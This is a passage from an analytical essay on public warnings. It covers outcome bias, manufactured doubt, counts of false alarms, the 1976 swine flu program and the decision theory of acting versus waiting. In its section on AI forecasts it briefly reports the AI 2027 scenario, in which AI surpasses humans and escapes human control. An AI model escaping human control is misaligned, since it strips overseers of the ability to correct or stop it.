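The sample of twenty students was very small, and each student saw both versions of every case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, who each saw only one version. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and it was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count. Psychologists usually consider a difference of 0.8 large.

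Baron and Hershey also found that people rate a safe choice lower if they learn that the gamble would have paid off. In one case, a man chose $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. A mayor who evacuates a town before a hurricane is in the same position. If the storm turns away, voters learn that staying would have been fine, and they may think less of a decision that was sensible when she made it.

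None of these experiments involved a public warning, but the same habit would affect how people judge warners. People who judge by outcomes will usually decide that the careful bridge inspector was wrong, and a single collapse will make her guessing colleague look wise. Hindsight strengthens this habit. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff told some people how an event had turned out. They judged that outcome to have been more likely than others did, were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them, and overestimated how much they would have known without it. After a disaster, an old warning therefore seems stronger than it did at the time.

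Baron and Hershey point out that it is sometimes sensible to judge a decision by its outcome. If we do not know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. We also learn about the odds from results when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly. Most listeners know little about the evidence behind a warning, so they have some excuse for looking at the warner's record, but they are wrong to draw firm conclusions from one or two results.

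### Manufactured doubt

Companies that would lose money if people believed a warning have sometimes paid to cast doubt on it. In January 1954, American cigarette makers published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to help fund research into smoking and health. For decades afterwards, they paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and lung cancer look unsettled. An executive at one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, described the aim in a 1969 memo, writing, "Doubt is our product." The companies didn't have to show that cigarettes were safe, because many people would keep smoking and governments would hesitate to act as long as the question seemed open.

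Other industries have used similar methods, including the chemical companies that attacked early research on the ozone layer. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that leaked documents and other sources show that some companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if anyone linked their products to a hazard. They suspect that this also helps explain why published lists of false alarms include so many dangers that are real or still in dispute. That is plausible, but some of the people who compiled those lists may have read the evidence differently.

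Money can produce false warnings as well. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. He did not tell readers that lawyers hoping to sue vaccine makers were paying him. Larger studies found no link, and the journal eventually retracted the paper.

Honest scientists also ask for more research, so such a call does not show that someone is manufacturing doubt. Asking doubters what result would change their minds helps distinguish the two. A scientist with a real objection can usually describe the missing experiment, and should accept its result. The cigarette companies kept calling the question open long after their own researchers had accepted that smoking caused cancer.

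### The fear of panic

Officials sometimes believe a warning but keep it from the public because they fear a panic. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011, the Japanese government had computer forecasts of where the wind would carry radioactive material but did not publish them at first. Thousands of people from the town of Namie fled to a district in the path of the fallout and stayed there for days. Goshi Hosono, one of the officials handling the crisis, later said that the government had held back data for fear of panic. President Trump gave the same reason in March 2020, when he told the journalist Bob Woodward that he was playing down the coronavirus.

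The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli began studying panic in the early 1950s, and in 1963 he helped found the Disaster Research Center. Its researchers went to hundreds of disasters and rarely found people fleeing wildly with no thought for others. When people do panic, it is usually because they think they are about to be trapped and can see the way out closing. More often people react too slowly. They check with neighbors, look for relatives or finish what they are doing. On September 11, 2001, about 99 percent of the people below the floors where the planes hit the World Trade Center got out, and most left in good order and helped each other.

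Officials who worry about panic may mean something broader than wild flight, though. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. That was a few thousand people, but more than 100,000 left. They left calmly, and many had heard confusing and contradictory reports, but most probably did not need to go. A public warning about a weak bank can do more harm, because customers who rush to withdraw their money may cause the failure they fear.

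Disaster research also deals mainly with sudden physical danger. Its findings give officials little reason to hide a fire or a radiation leak, but they are weaker evidence of how people respond to years of warnings about a technology they cannot see or escape.

### Why scientists understate

Experts may weaken their own warnings before anyone else can doubt them. In *Climate change prediction*, Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues (2013) compared earlier projections of climate change with what had happened since. Temperatures had risen roughly as projected, but several other changes had come faster. In 2001, for instance, the best estimate was that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 millimeters a year from 1993 to 2006.

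Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and skepticism, and they may come to feel that a dramatic result is less scientific than a dull one, so they ask for more evidence before they accept it. They also risk their reputations more by raising a false alarm, which they may become known for, than by missing a danger that everyone else missed too.

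Omissions can have the same effect. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, gave a range for how much the sea would rise this century. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because scientists could not yet model it well. The panel said so, but many people who repeated the figures did not mention the exclusion.

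A few measurements from one science are not enough to show that scientists in general understate danger. Many have reasons to overstate it, since journals, newspapers and funders favor striking results. The pressure to understate is probably greatest in official assessments, where hundreds of scientists have to agree on the wording, and weaker in single papers. If only the careful experts hedge, the most memorable warnings will tend to come from less careful people, and listeners who have learned to distrust those people may miss the experts' quieter warnings.

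### When disbelief is reasonable

A skeptic can reply that disbelief is often the best a listener can do, though most of these explanations make it sound like a defect. People hear far more warnings than they could check. Hansen and Tickner mention alarms about coffee and pancreatic cancer, fluoridated water, and vaccines and autism. Anyone who had acted on all three would have given up coffee needlessly and left their children unprotected against measles.

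Someone who cannot examine the evidence has to judge a warning by cruder signs, such as whether other experts are worried, whether the warner has been right before and whether anyone is paying her. Much the same signs misled people in the experiments. They are fairly reliable when the other experts have checked the evidence themselves and the warner has a long record, but unreliable when everyone is taking cues from everyone else or the record is a single case.

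Disbelief can be reasonable even when a disaster follows the warning. In March 2009 Giampaolo Giuliani, an Italian laboratory technician, used readings of radon gas to predict a major earthquake near the town of Sulmona. No earthquake came, and the authorities accused him of spreading alarm. About a week later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, some 30 miles from Sulmona. Seismologists had still been right to doubt him, because nobody had shown that radon could predict earthquakes, and evacuating Sulmona would not have saved anyone in L'Aquila.

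But a senior civil protection official had gone further and told the public there was no danger, which nobody had evidence for either. A court later convicted him of manslaughter along with six scientists, who won their appeals. Their prosecution is also an exception to the rule that scientists have more to fear from raising a false alarm than from missing a real danger.

### Clarke and Eddy's test

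Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both worked on security at the White House, proposed a way to identify warnings that deserve attention. In *Warnings* (2017), they describe seven disasters that experts had predicted, including the flooding of New Orleans in Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima accident and the financial crisis of 2008. They call these experts Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth who foresaw disasters but convinced no one.

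Clarke and Eddy's test, the "Cassandra coefficient", has four parts: the warning, the people who must act on it, the person who gives it and the critics who reject it. For each, they list features that recurred in their cases. For example, the danger may be something that has never happened before, and responsibility for it may be spread over so many officials that none of them acts. The warner is typically a proven expert who works from data, while the critics may lack expertise or have a personal stake in the accepted view. Clarke and Eddy think we should look more closely at a warning the more of these features it has. They do not claim that a high score proves the danger is real, and they recommend monitoring and inexpensive precautions before anything drastic.

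Much of this is sensible, and it is better to ask whether a warner has data than whether she is likeable. But Clarke and Eddy built the test from seven warners who had been right. To know whether a feature separates true warnings from false ones, we also need to know how common it is among the false ones, and we can't learn that from these seven cases. Suppose that 10 warnings in 100 are true and that all 10 come from experts with data. If one in ten of the false warnings also comes from an expert with data, 19 warnings pass the test and about half of those are true. If nine in ten do, 91 pass and only 10 of those are true.

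Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst who has been called a Cassandra, was right in one prominent warning and wrong in another, although she was an expert working from data both times. In 2007 she downgraded Citigroup after noticing that it was paying out more to shareholders than it earned, and the financial crisis proved her right. In December 2010 she said on television that American local governments could have 50 to 100 sizable defaults, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nothing close to that followed.

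Some of the features also measure how badly people are treating a warning, not whether it is true. Officials avoid responsibility for imaginary dangers as well as real ones, and people who give baseless warnings are criticized too. Hindsight can also distort the scores, since Fischhoff's work suggests that anyone who scores an old warning after the disaster is likely to find its evidence more convincing than it seemed at the time. A fair trial of the test would require people to score many warnings before anyone knew the outcomes, then see whether the warnings with high scores came true more often than the rest.

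## How often early warnings prove false

Clarke and Eddy built their test from warnings that came true, so it can't show how often warnings prove false. Measuring that would require a list of every early warning and its outcome, which nobody has kept. Some researchers have started from alarms that critics call false and others from warnings that made the news, and their answers differ greatly.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

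The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case studies called *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The first, in 2001, contained only cases in which people failed to act in time on a real hazard. Its editors had asked industry representatives for cases in which a precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed people in industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Many came from a catalogue by critics of such warnings, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which begins with a 1959 scare over cranberries.

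Hansen and Tickner set two conditions for a real false alarm. First, the authorities must have suspected a danger and taken compulsory action, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Second, later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose the suspected danger. For this evidence they relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national agencies and scientific journals. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

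| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Somebody raised an alarm, but no authority acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution carried dangers of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
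| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The critics were plainly wrong about some of these, including the ozone layer, global warming, and second-hand smoke and lung cancer. In other cases they mistook a sensible compromise for an overreaction. Nitrites in bacon can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 American regulators kept nitrites legal, lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of these chemicals.

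One of the four false alarms concerned saccharin, an artificial sweetener. The United States required a warning label on it in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it does not do so in people, but nobody could have known that at the time.

Another early warning concerned food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. In 1968, the Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no new uses until the 1980s, after a World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe to eat.

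Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, broke out in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected another bad year and had farmers plant extra corn in 1971. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather was different.

Hansen and Tickner judge that the four false alarms cost mainly money, apart from the deaths and injuries that followed the swine flu vaccinations. They add that the alarms prompted useful research and that the saccharin alarm encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. But nobody has worked out how much was lost by delaying irradiation. The Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiation's benefits would be more than twice its costs, and irradiation kills bacteria that make people ill, so the delay probably caused some illness. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene could have prevented the same illness. That is a good answer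 only if food producers did improve their hygiene, which Hansen and Tickner concede is unclear.

### What the count leaves out

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards, and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking justified precautions. Their study is good evidence that published lists of health scares are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that most warnings are true.

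One reason Hansen and Tickner found few false alarms is that they counted needless rules, and regulators act on only some of the warnings they receive. Suppose that people issue 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are true, and that an agency acts on the 20 with the best evidence. If 18 of those 20 are true, the agency has made only two needless rules, although 900 of the warnings were false. It has also missed 82 real dangers. Hansen and Tickner suggest that lawsuits and cost-benefit requirements make agencies slow to act. A slow agency will make few needless rules and miss many dangers, even if most of the warnings it receives are false.

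A false alarm can also do harm without leading to any rule. British health authorities kept recommending the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella after Wakefield's study, so that scare falls outside the definition. But many parents refused the vaccine, and a measles outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 caused more than 1,000 reported cases and one death. The scare over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, also falls outside the definition. The maker stopped selling the drug in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, which later research did not link to it. American women then had no approved drug for morning sickness for 30 years.

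If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, and authorities had acted on every one, the share of false alarms would rise from 5 percent to 41 percent. In at least one of these cases, mobile phones, newer evidence points towards harmlessness. Hansen and Tickner thought there was too little evidence on people who had used mobile phones for more than ten years, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer even among long-term users.

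Hansen and Tickner also count a danger as real if it did some of the suspected harm, even if the warnings greatly overstated it. Some critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes or crops. A federal assessment in 1996 found no known damage in most forests but found damage in some sensitive ones, especially the high-elevation spruce and fir forests of the East. The critics were therefore wrong, but so was anyone who predicted that forests would die across the whole country, and the count does not record that kind of error.

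The comparison with misses is also weak because the agency's editors searched for misses, while the critics searched for false alarms. The size of each collection depends on how hard that group looked, so we can't use the sizes to judge which kind of mistake is more common.

### Starting from the warnings

It is fairer to start with a set of warnings, whatever people now think of them, and check how each one turned out. The sociologist Allan Mazur did this in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), which J. W. Anderson reviewed for the magazine Resources. Mazur took 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which Edward Lawless had collected in the 1970s. With another generation's evidence, he judged that 18 of the warnings had been valid and 13 (42 percent) had been false.

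Part of the gap between Mazur's figure and Hansen and Tickner's comes from how they classified doubtful cases. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, the American government warned that some cranberries carried traces of a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. Mazur counts this warning as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner leave it undecided.

Thirty-one cases are too few to give a precise rate of false alarms. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths. But Lawless chose warnings that had become controversies, so he would have left out those that everyone ignored and those so clearly right that nobody argued about them.

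Because Mazur's set included both true and false warnings, he could look for early signs that distinguished them. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from a government official or an advocacy group. They were also more often true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of health scares. In these cases, how hard sources or journalists had promoted a warning did not indicate whether the danger was real, although people often call a warning alarmist because of the publicity around it.

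The signs are only rough guides. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned about DDT and other pesticides, lacked both. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist, and her readers already had the cranberry scare and the birth defects from the drug thalidomide on their minds. Yet she was right that pesticides were killing wildlife. Mazur also tested the signs on the same cases he drew them from, so they may work less well on new warnings.

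### The swine flu program of 1976

The American campaign against swine flu is the best documented of the four false alarms. In early 1976, influenza spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died after going on a forced march while ill. Most of the virus samples were of that winter's ordinary strain, but a few were of a new strain resembling the virus of 1918 and 1919, which had killed 40 to 50 million people worldwide. Blood tests showed that about 200 recruits had caught the new strain, apparently from one another. Nearly all of these cases were reported to be mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, by the man who was then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

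Experts had good reasons to worry. People under 50 had no antibodies to the new strain. New strains had often caused a few cases late in one flu season and spread widely in the next. The last two pandemics, in 1957 and 1968, had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans. A weaker reason was a popular theory, based on only three epidemics, that major flu epidemics came every 11 years and another was nearly due.

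The government also had little time. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not start again for months. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the entire population before the next flu season. President Ford agreed. On March 24 he announced the plan alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines, and asked Congress for $135 million.

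A few people objected. One member of the CDC's advisory committee wanted to store the vaccine and wait for clearer signs of a pandemic. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader's Health Research Group told Congress that everyone was being overly alarmist. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

Vaccination began on October 1, after manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims. Health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). No swine flu epidemic appeared, but doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that often paralyzes people and sometimes kills them. By mid-December the CDC had heard of 107 cases,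 including six deaths, and on December 16 the government suspended the program.

Some people develop Guillain-Barré syndrome every year without being vaccinated, so investigators had to estimate how many cases were above the usual number. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 patients who fell ill between October and January, of whom 532 had recently been vaccinated. A comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated adults suggested just under one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 among 45 million people. A later review, *Guillain‐Barré syndrome*, gives a lower rate of 4.9 to 5.9 cases per million, which would mean about 220 to 270 extra cases.

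Federal, state and local agencies spent about $125 million on the program. More than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost the federal government another $100 million. A false alarm can also make people less willing to believe the same officials next time, as Mazur points out, and that harm is harder to measure.

Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, dismissed Sencer and commissioned an independent study of what had gone wrong. The study, Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), rejected the rumor that Ford had acted for political gain. Neustadt and Fineberg considered the program a success in some respects, since it had vaccinated twice as many people as any earlier flu campaign and its monitoring had caught a rare side effect. But they thought that specialists had been overconfident in theories with little evidence, and that officials had committed themselves to more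 than they had to.

In *Reflections*, the book's last chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. The egg supply forced a quick decision about production, but the government could have stored the vaccine and promised to start vaccinating after a second outbreak of a certain size. Almost every expert Sencer heard from thought a pandemic was less likely than not, but health officials refused to put a number on the chance, and nobody decided in advance what evidence would change the plan.

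Sencer and Millar, who both worked on the program at the CDC, defend the decision to vaccinate early, although they accept that it deserves serious debate. Officials feared that if they waited for a second outbreak, the disease would spread faster than anyone could organize vaccinations. Sencer and Millar think it is better to overreact than to do too little when lives are at stake.

The program's record supports those who doubted that vaccination could wait until swine flu returned. Some skeptical officials later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months of its return. But at the program's rate of 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have taken 44 weeks. People would have lined up faster during an epidemic, but probably not five times faster, as a two-month campaign would have required. In 1957, people had received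 only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before massive outbreaks began.

Neustadt and Fineberg are more convincing about the lack of any plan to reconsider. Waiting would have led to more deaths if a pandemic had come. None came, and vaccinating early paralyzed people for no benefit. The choice depended largely on how likely a pandemic was, which officials had declined to estimate. By October, the virus had gone about eight months without spreading again, and the chance was surely lower than it had looked in March. With scheduled reviews, officials could have taken that into account. Hansen and Tickner think that, given what scientists knew in 1976, mass vaccination was not obviously an overreaction, even with hindsight. If they are right, at least one of their four false alarms was a justified warning that happened not to come true.

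### The critics' best evidence

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reviewed many environmental scares in *But Is It True?* (1995) and found little evidence for most of them. His verdicts have not held up well. Hansen and Tickner attributed seven of the 88 cases on their list to him, including acid rain and global warming. They judged five of the seven to be real dangers and none to be a false alarm.

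Wildavsky was better at explaining how warnings come to be exaggerated. In an article for the online encyclopedia Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky criticize the practice of giving animals huge doses of a chemical and assuming that a small dose does proportionally less harm to people. Their example is liquor, which would kill most of us if we drank two gallons in an hour. Two gallons is 256 ounces, so if harm were proportional to the dose, we would expect about one death whenever 256 people drank an ounce each. Many other chemicals probably have a safe dose too, though some may not.

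Viscusi and Gayer (Regulation, 2002) describe another source of exaggeration. When regulators are unsure of several numbers, they tend to choose a cautious value for each and then multiply them. If they double each of four numbers, they overstate the danger by a factor of 16. By Viscusi and Gayer's adjusted figures, one American rule on drinking water cost $600,000 for each life it saved, while another cost $274 billion. Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, the second rule would not count as a false alarm if the chemicals did even slight harm of the kind regulators suspected.

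New media have long caused alarm too. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben compares current fears about social media with earlier ones about radio. In 1941, Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben describes a cycle in which politicians ask scientists for answers and the scientists start almost from scratch. By the time they have good evidence, the public is worrying about a newer technology.

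This history is a reason to expect exaggerated fears whenever a new medium spreads. It is weaker evidence that past fears were baseless, because a society that keeps moving from one fear to the next never finds out which were justified. Orben mainly criticizes how slowly and inefficiently scientists study each new technology.

Other critics point to failed predictions that technology would destroy civilization. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces these to the First World War, after which many writers expected ever more powerful weapons to end civilization. Later generations feared nuclear war, pollution, running out of resources, overpopulation (including the famine Ehrlich predicted) and global warming. Civilization has survived so far, and Palladium suggests that the demand for such predictions has causes other than their plausibility.

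Some of these dangers remain, but even if we count all five predictions as failures, they tell us only a little about the next one. If each had a one-in-two chance of coming true, we would see five failures in a row only about 3 percent of the time, so such predictions are probably right less than half the time. But if each had a one-in-ten chance, we would see five failures 59 percent of the time, and a one-in-ten chance of losing civilization would still be enormous. The record is also biased, because people can review it only if civilization survived. Palladium accepts that we need to judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

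Perhaps the most serious evidence concerns how people respond to a danger. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's other nuclear plants gradually shut down, utilities burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to use less electricity, and that about 1,280 more people died during very cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities they studied alone. They concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

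The estimate is uncertain because it is hard to separate the effect of prices from other changes after the disaster, such as public campaigns to save electricity. Fukushima was also not a false alarm, since three reactors had melted down. Hansen and Tickner would presumably class the shutdown as a precaution with its own dangers. But a count of false alarms leaves out deaths like these, and a government weighing a precaution needs to include them.

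### Forecasts of AI

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that most people had expected too little progress, although those who dismiss warnings about AI often call the technology overhyped. The public and superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

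Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but AI had reached 94 percent by September. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026.

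Todd also checked *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses human abilities and escapes human control. He reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts, although many readers had found its pace absurd.

Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual score of 40.7 percent. The same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. Todd says his own forecasts improved once he accepted that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so errors may shrink as others make the same adjustment.

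These are mostly forecasts of what AI can do, and forecasts of harm have a different record. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Anyone who predicted mass unemployment from the test scores would have been wrong so far. A post on Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

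A warning about AI usually depends on two predictions, that AI will gain some ability and that the ability will lead to harm. Suppose that in 2024 somebody gave AI a one-in-five chance of being able to break into most company networks by 2026, and a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster if it could. That made the chance of disaster 2 percent. If AI does gain the ability, the chance rises to 10 percent, which is a good reason to take the warning more seriously, but a disaster is still unlikely. To estimate the remaining risk, we need evidence about how people will use the ability and how well others can defend against it, which test scores do not provide.

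## When to act on a doubtful warning and when to wait

It can be worth paying to prevent an unlikely disaster. Suppose scientists warn of a danger that would cost a country $100 billion if it is real, and the government can avert half of that loss by spending $1 billion on protection. The protection saves $50 billion if the danger is real, but the $1 billion is wasted if it isn't. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the average gain from acting is 50p − 1 billion dollars, which is positive whenever p is more than 2 percent.

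The general rule is to act when

probability of the danger × loss that protection would avert > cost of protection.

Only the part of the loss that the government can prevent counts. If the same $1 billion would prevent a hundredth of the loss, the government could at best break even, even if the danger were certain. It also has to weigh any harm the protection does, such as the paralysis that followed some swine flu vaccinations.

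If a warning has a 5 percent chance of being true, the government gains $1.5 billion on average by acting on it. Over 20 such warnings, it would spend $20 billion and save $50 billion on average. But voters would see about 19 expensive precautions against dangers that never existed, and they might well conclude that their government listens to alarmists.

### The smoke detector principle

The body's defenses also produce many false alarms, and *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains them in the same way. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. If running away always works and uses 100 calories, and the animal would lose 10,000 calories in an attack, it does better to run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. When the chance is just above 1 percent, about 99 out of 100 escapes are unnecessary. Natural selection should therefore favor animals that often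 run when there is no danger, just as people accept a smoke detector that reacts to burnt toast because they want it to catch every real fire.

Nesse thinks this helps explain why doctors can often safely suppress a cough or a fever, since the body tends to respond more strongly than it needs to. But occasionally the response is necessary, and a patient whose cough is suppressed too much after surgery can develop pneumonia. Ignoring public warnings can likewise do no harm most of the time and great harm occasionally.

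The principle applies only when the response costs much less than the harm. If protection in the first example cost $40 billion, the government should act only if the danger were more than 80 percent likely. Halting an entire technology therefore usually requires much better evidence than monitoring it.

### What a year of study is worth

So far the government has had to choose between acting now and never acting, but usually it can also wait and find out more. Suppose that a year of study would settle whether the danger is real. If it is not, the government keeps its $1 billion. If it is, the government buys the protection a year late, and the disaster may already have struck. Let h be the chance that a real danger strikes within the year. At a 5 percent probability of danger, the average gain from waiting, in billions of dollars, is

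0.05 × (50 × (1 − h) − 1).

For simplicity, this counts the cost of protection even if the disaster comes first.

| Chance that a real danger strikes within the year | Average gain from waiting | Average gain from acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.45 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 20% | $1.95 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 38% | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

Waiting saves $1 billion in 19 cases out of 20, or $0.95 billion on average. But by waiting, the government also loses an average of $2.5 billion × h, because the protection may come too late. The saving and the loss are equal when h is 38 percent.

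A government can therefore wait without ignoring the warning. If h is 20 percent, waiting is clearly the better choice, but there is a 1 percent chance that the disaster will strike during the study. If it does, the government will look negligent even though its decision was sound.

The same reasoning applies to climate policy. In an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting is the better choice when scientists are learning fast and the climate is changing slowly, while acting early is better when learning is slow and a sudden tipping point may be near.

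The study also needs a reasonable chance of settling the question. Let q be that chance, and suppose the government buys the protection anyway if the study fails. Waiting then beats acting only if 0.95q is greater than 2.5h. If h, the chance that a real danger strikes within the year, is one in ten, the study needs at least a 26 percent chance of settling the question. If nobody does the study, the government gains nothing by waiting and is exposed to the danger all year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar point about proposals to slow down AI, where extra time is valuable only if safety researchers use it to develop protections.

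### Option value

In the 1970s, economists worked out the general argument for keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about developing natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, the development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the land would be undeveloped. Planners who treat their best estimate of that value as final will build too often.

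In an example adapted from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, keeping a forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as the source of a new drug, and 60 if it doesn't. The chances are even, so keeping it forever is worth 190 on average. Clearing it for farmland is worth 200 now, or 140 if the planner waits. A planner who has to make a final choice today will clear it. But one who can wait for biologists to survey the forest will keep it if they find something valuable and clear it if they don't, which is worth 230 on average. The extra 30 compared with clearing it now is the option value, the gain from leaving a decision open until better information arrives.

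*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that this gain exists even for a planner who cares only about the average outcome, but that it disappears if nobody learns anything by waiting.

Option value is a reason to protect the forest, because clearing it can't be undone. In the earlier example it was a reason to delay protection, because the government could not get its $1 billion back. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that most environmental problems involve both kinds of irreversibility. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot recover the money if the smoke proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years even if emissions fall sharply, which is a reason to act now.

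The case for waiting can be strong. In Pindyck's simplest model, the government can't recover any of a policy's cost, and estimates of the harm from pollution change over time. If the estimates typically move by 20 percent a year with no overall trend, and the discount rate is 4 percent, the government should wait until the harm looks twice as large as an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would require. The model assumes the policy is all or nothing, but Pindyck notes that governments can often start with something more limited.

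Rules can also be hard to reverse for political reasons. Officials who lift a restriction may take the blame for any later harm, while few people notice the benefits lost by keeping it. A ban can prevent people from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it. The American halt on new uses of food irradiation, for example, lasted more than a decade.

The word "irreversible" can be misleading. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. When deciding whether to act or wait, it is more useful to ask how hard it would be to get back to something equally good. Nobody can replace an extinct species the way a company can replace money it wasted on smoke-cleaning equipment.

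### Trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a critic of environmental scares, thought that societies should usually let new technologies go ahead and deal with problems as they appeared. His *Anticipation versus resilience* distinguishes between two strategies. Anticipation means trying to avoid hypothetical hazards, for instance by banning the sale of a drug. Resilience means being able to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, for instance by having a biomedical industry that can create new drugs for new diseases.

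Wildavsky's main argument is that people are bad at predicting. To prevent a particular disaster, they need to know what will happen, when, how and on what scale, and then act on that knowledge. If they guess wrong, they have spent their money on a hazard that never comes. But wealth, skills and general knowledge help with almost any hazard, including those nobody predicted. People also learn to cope by dealing with small failures. A society that forbids every experiment that might go wrong loses the chance to learn from such failures and keeps whatever dangers the old technology had.

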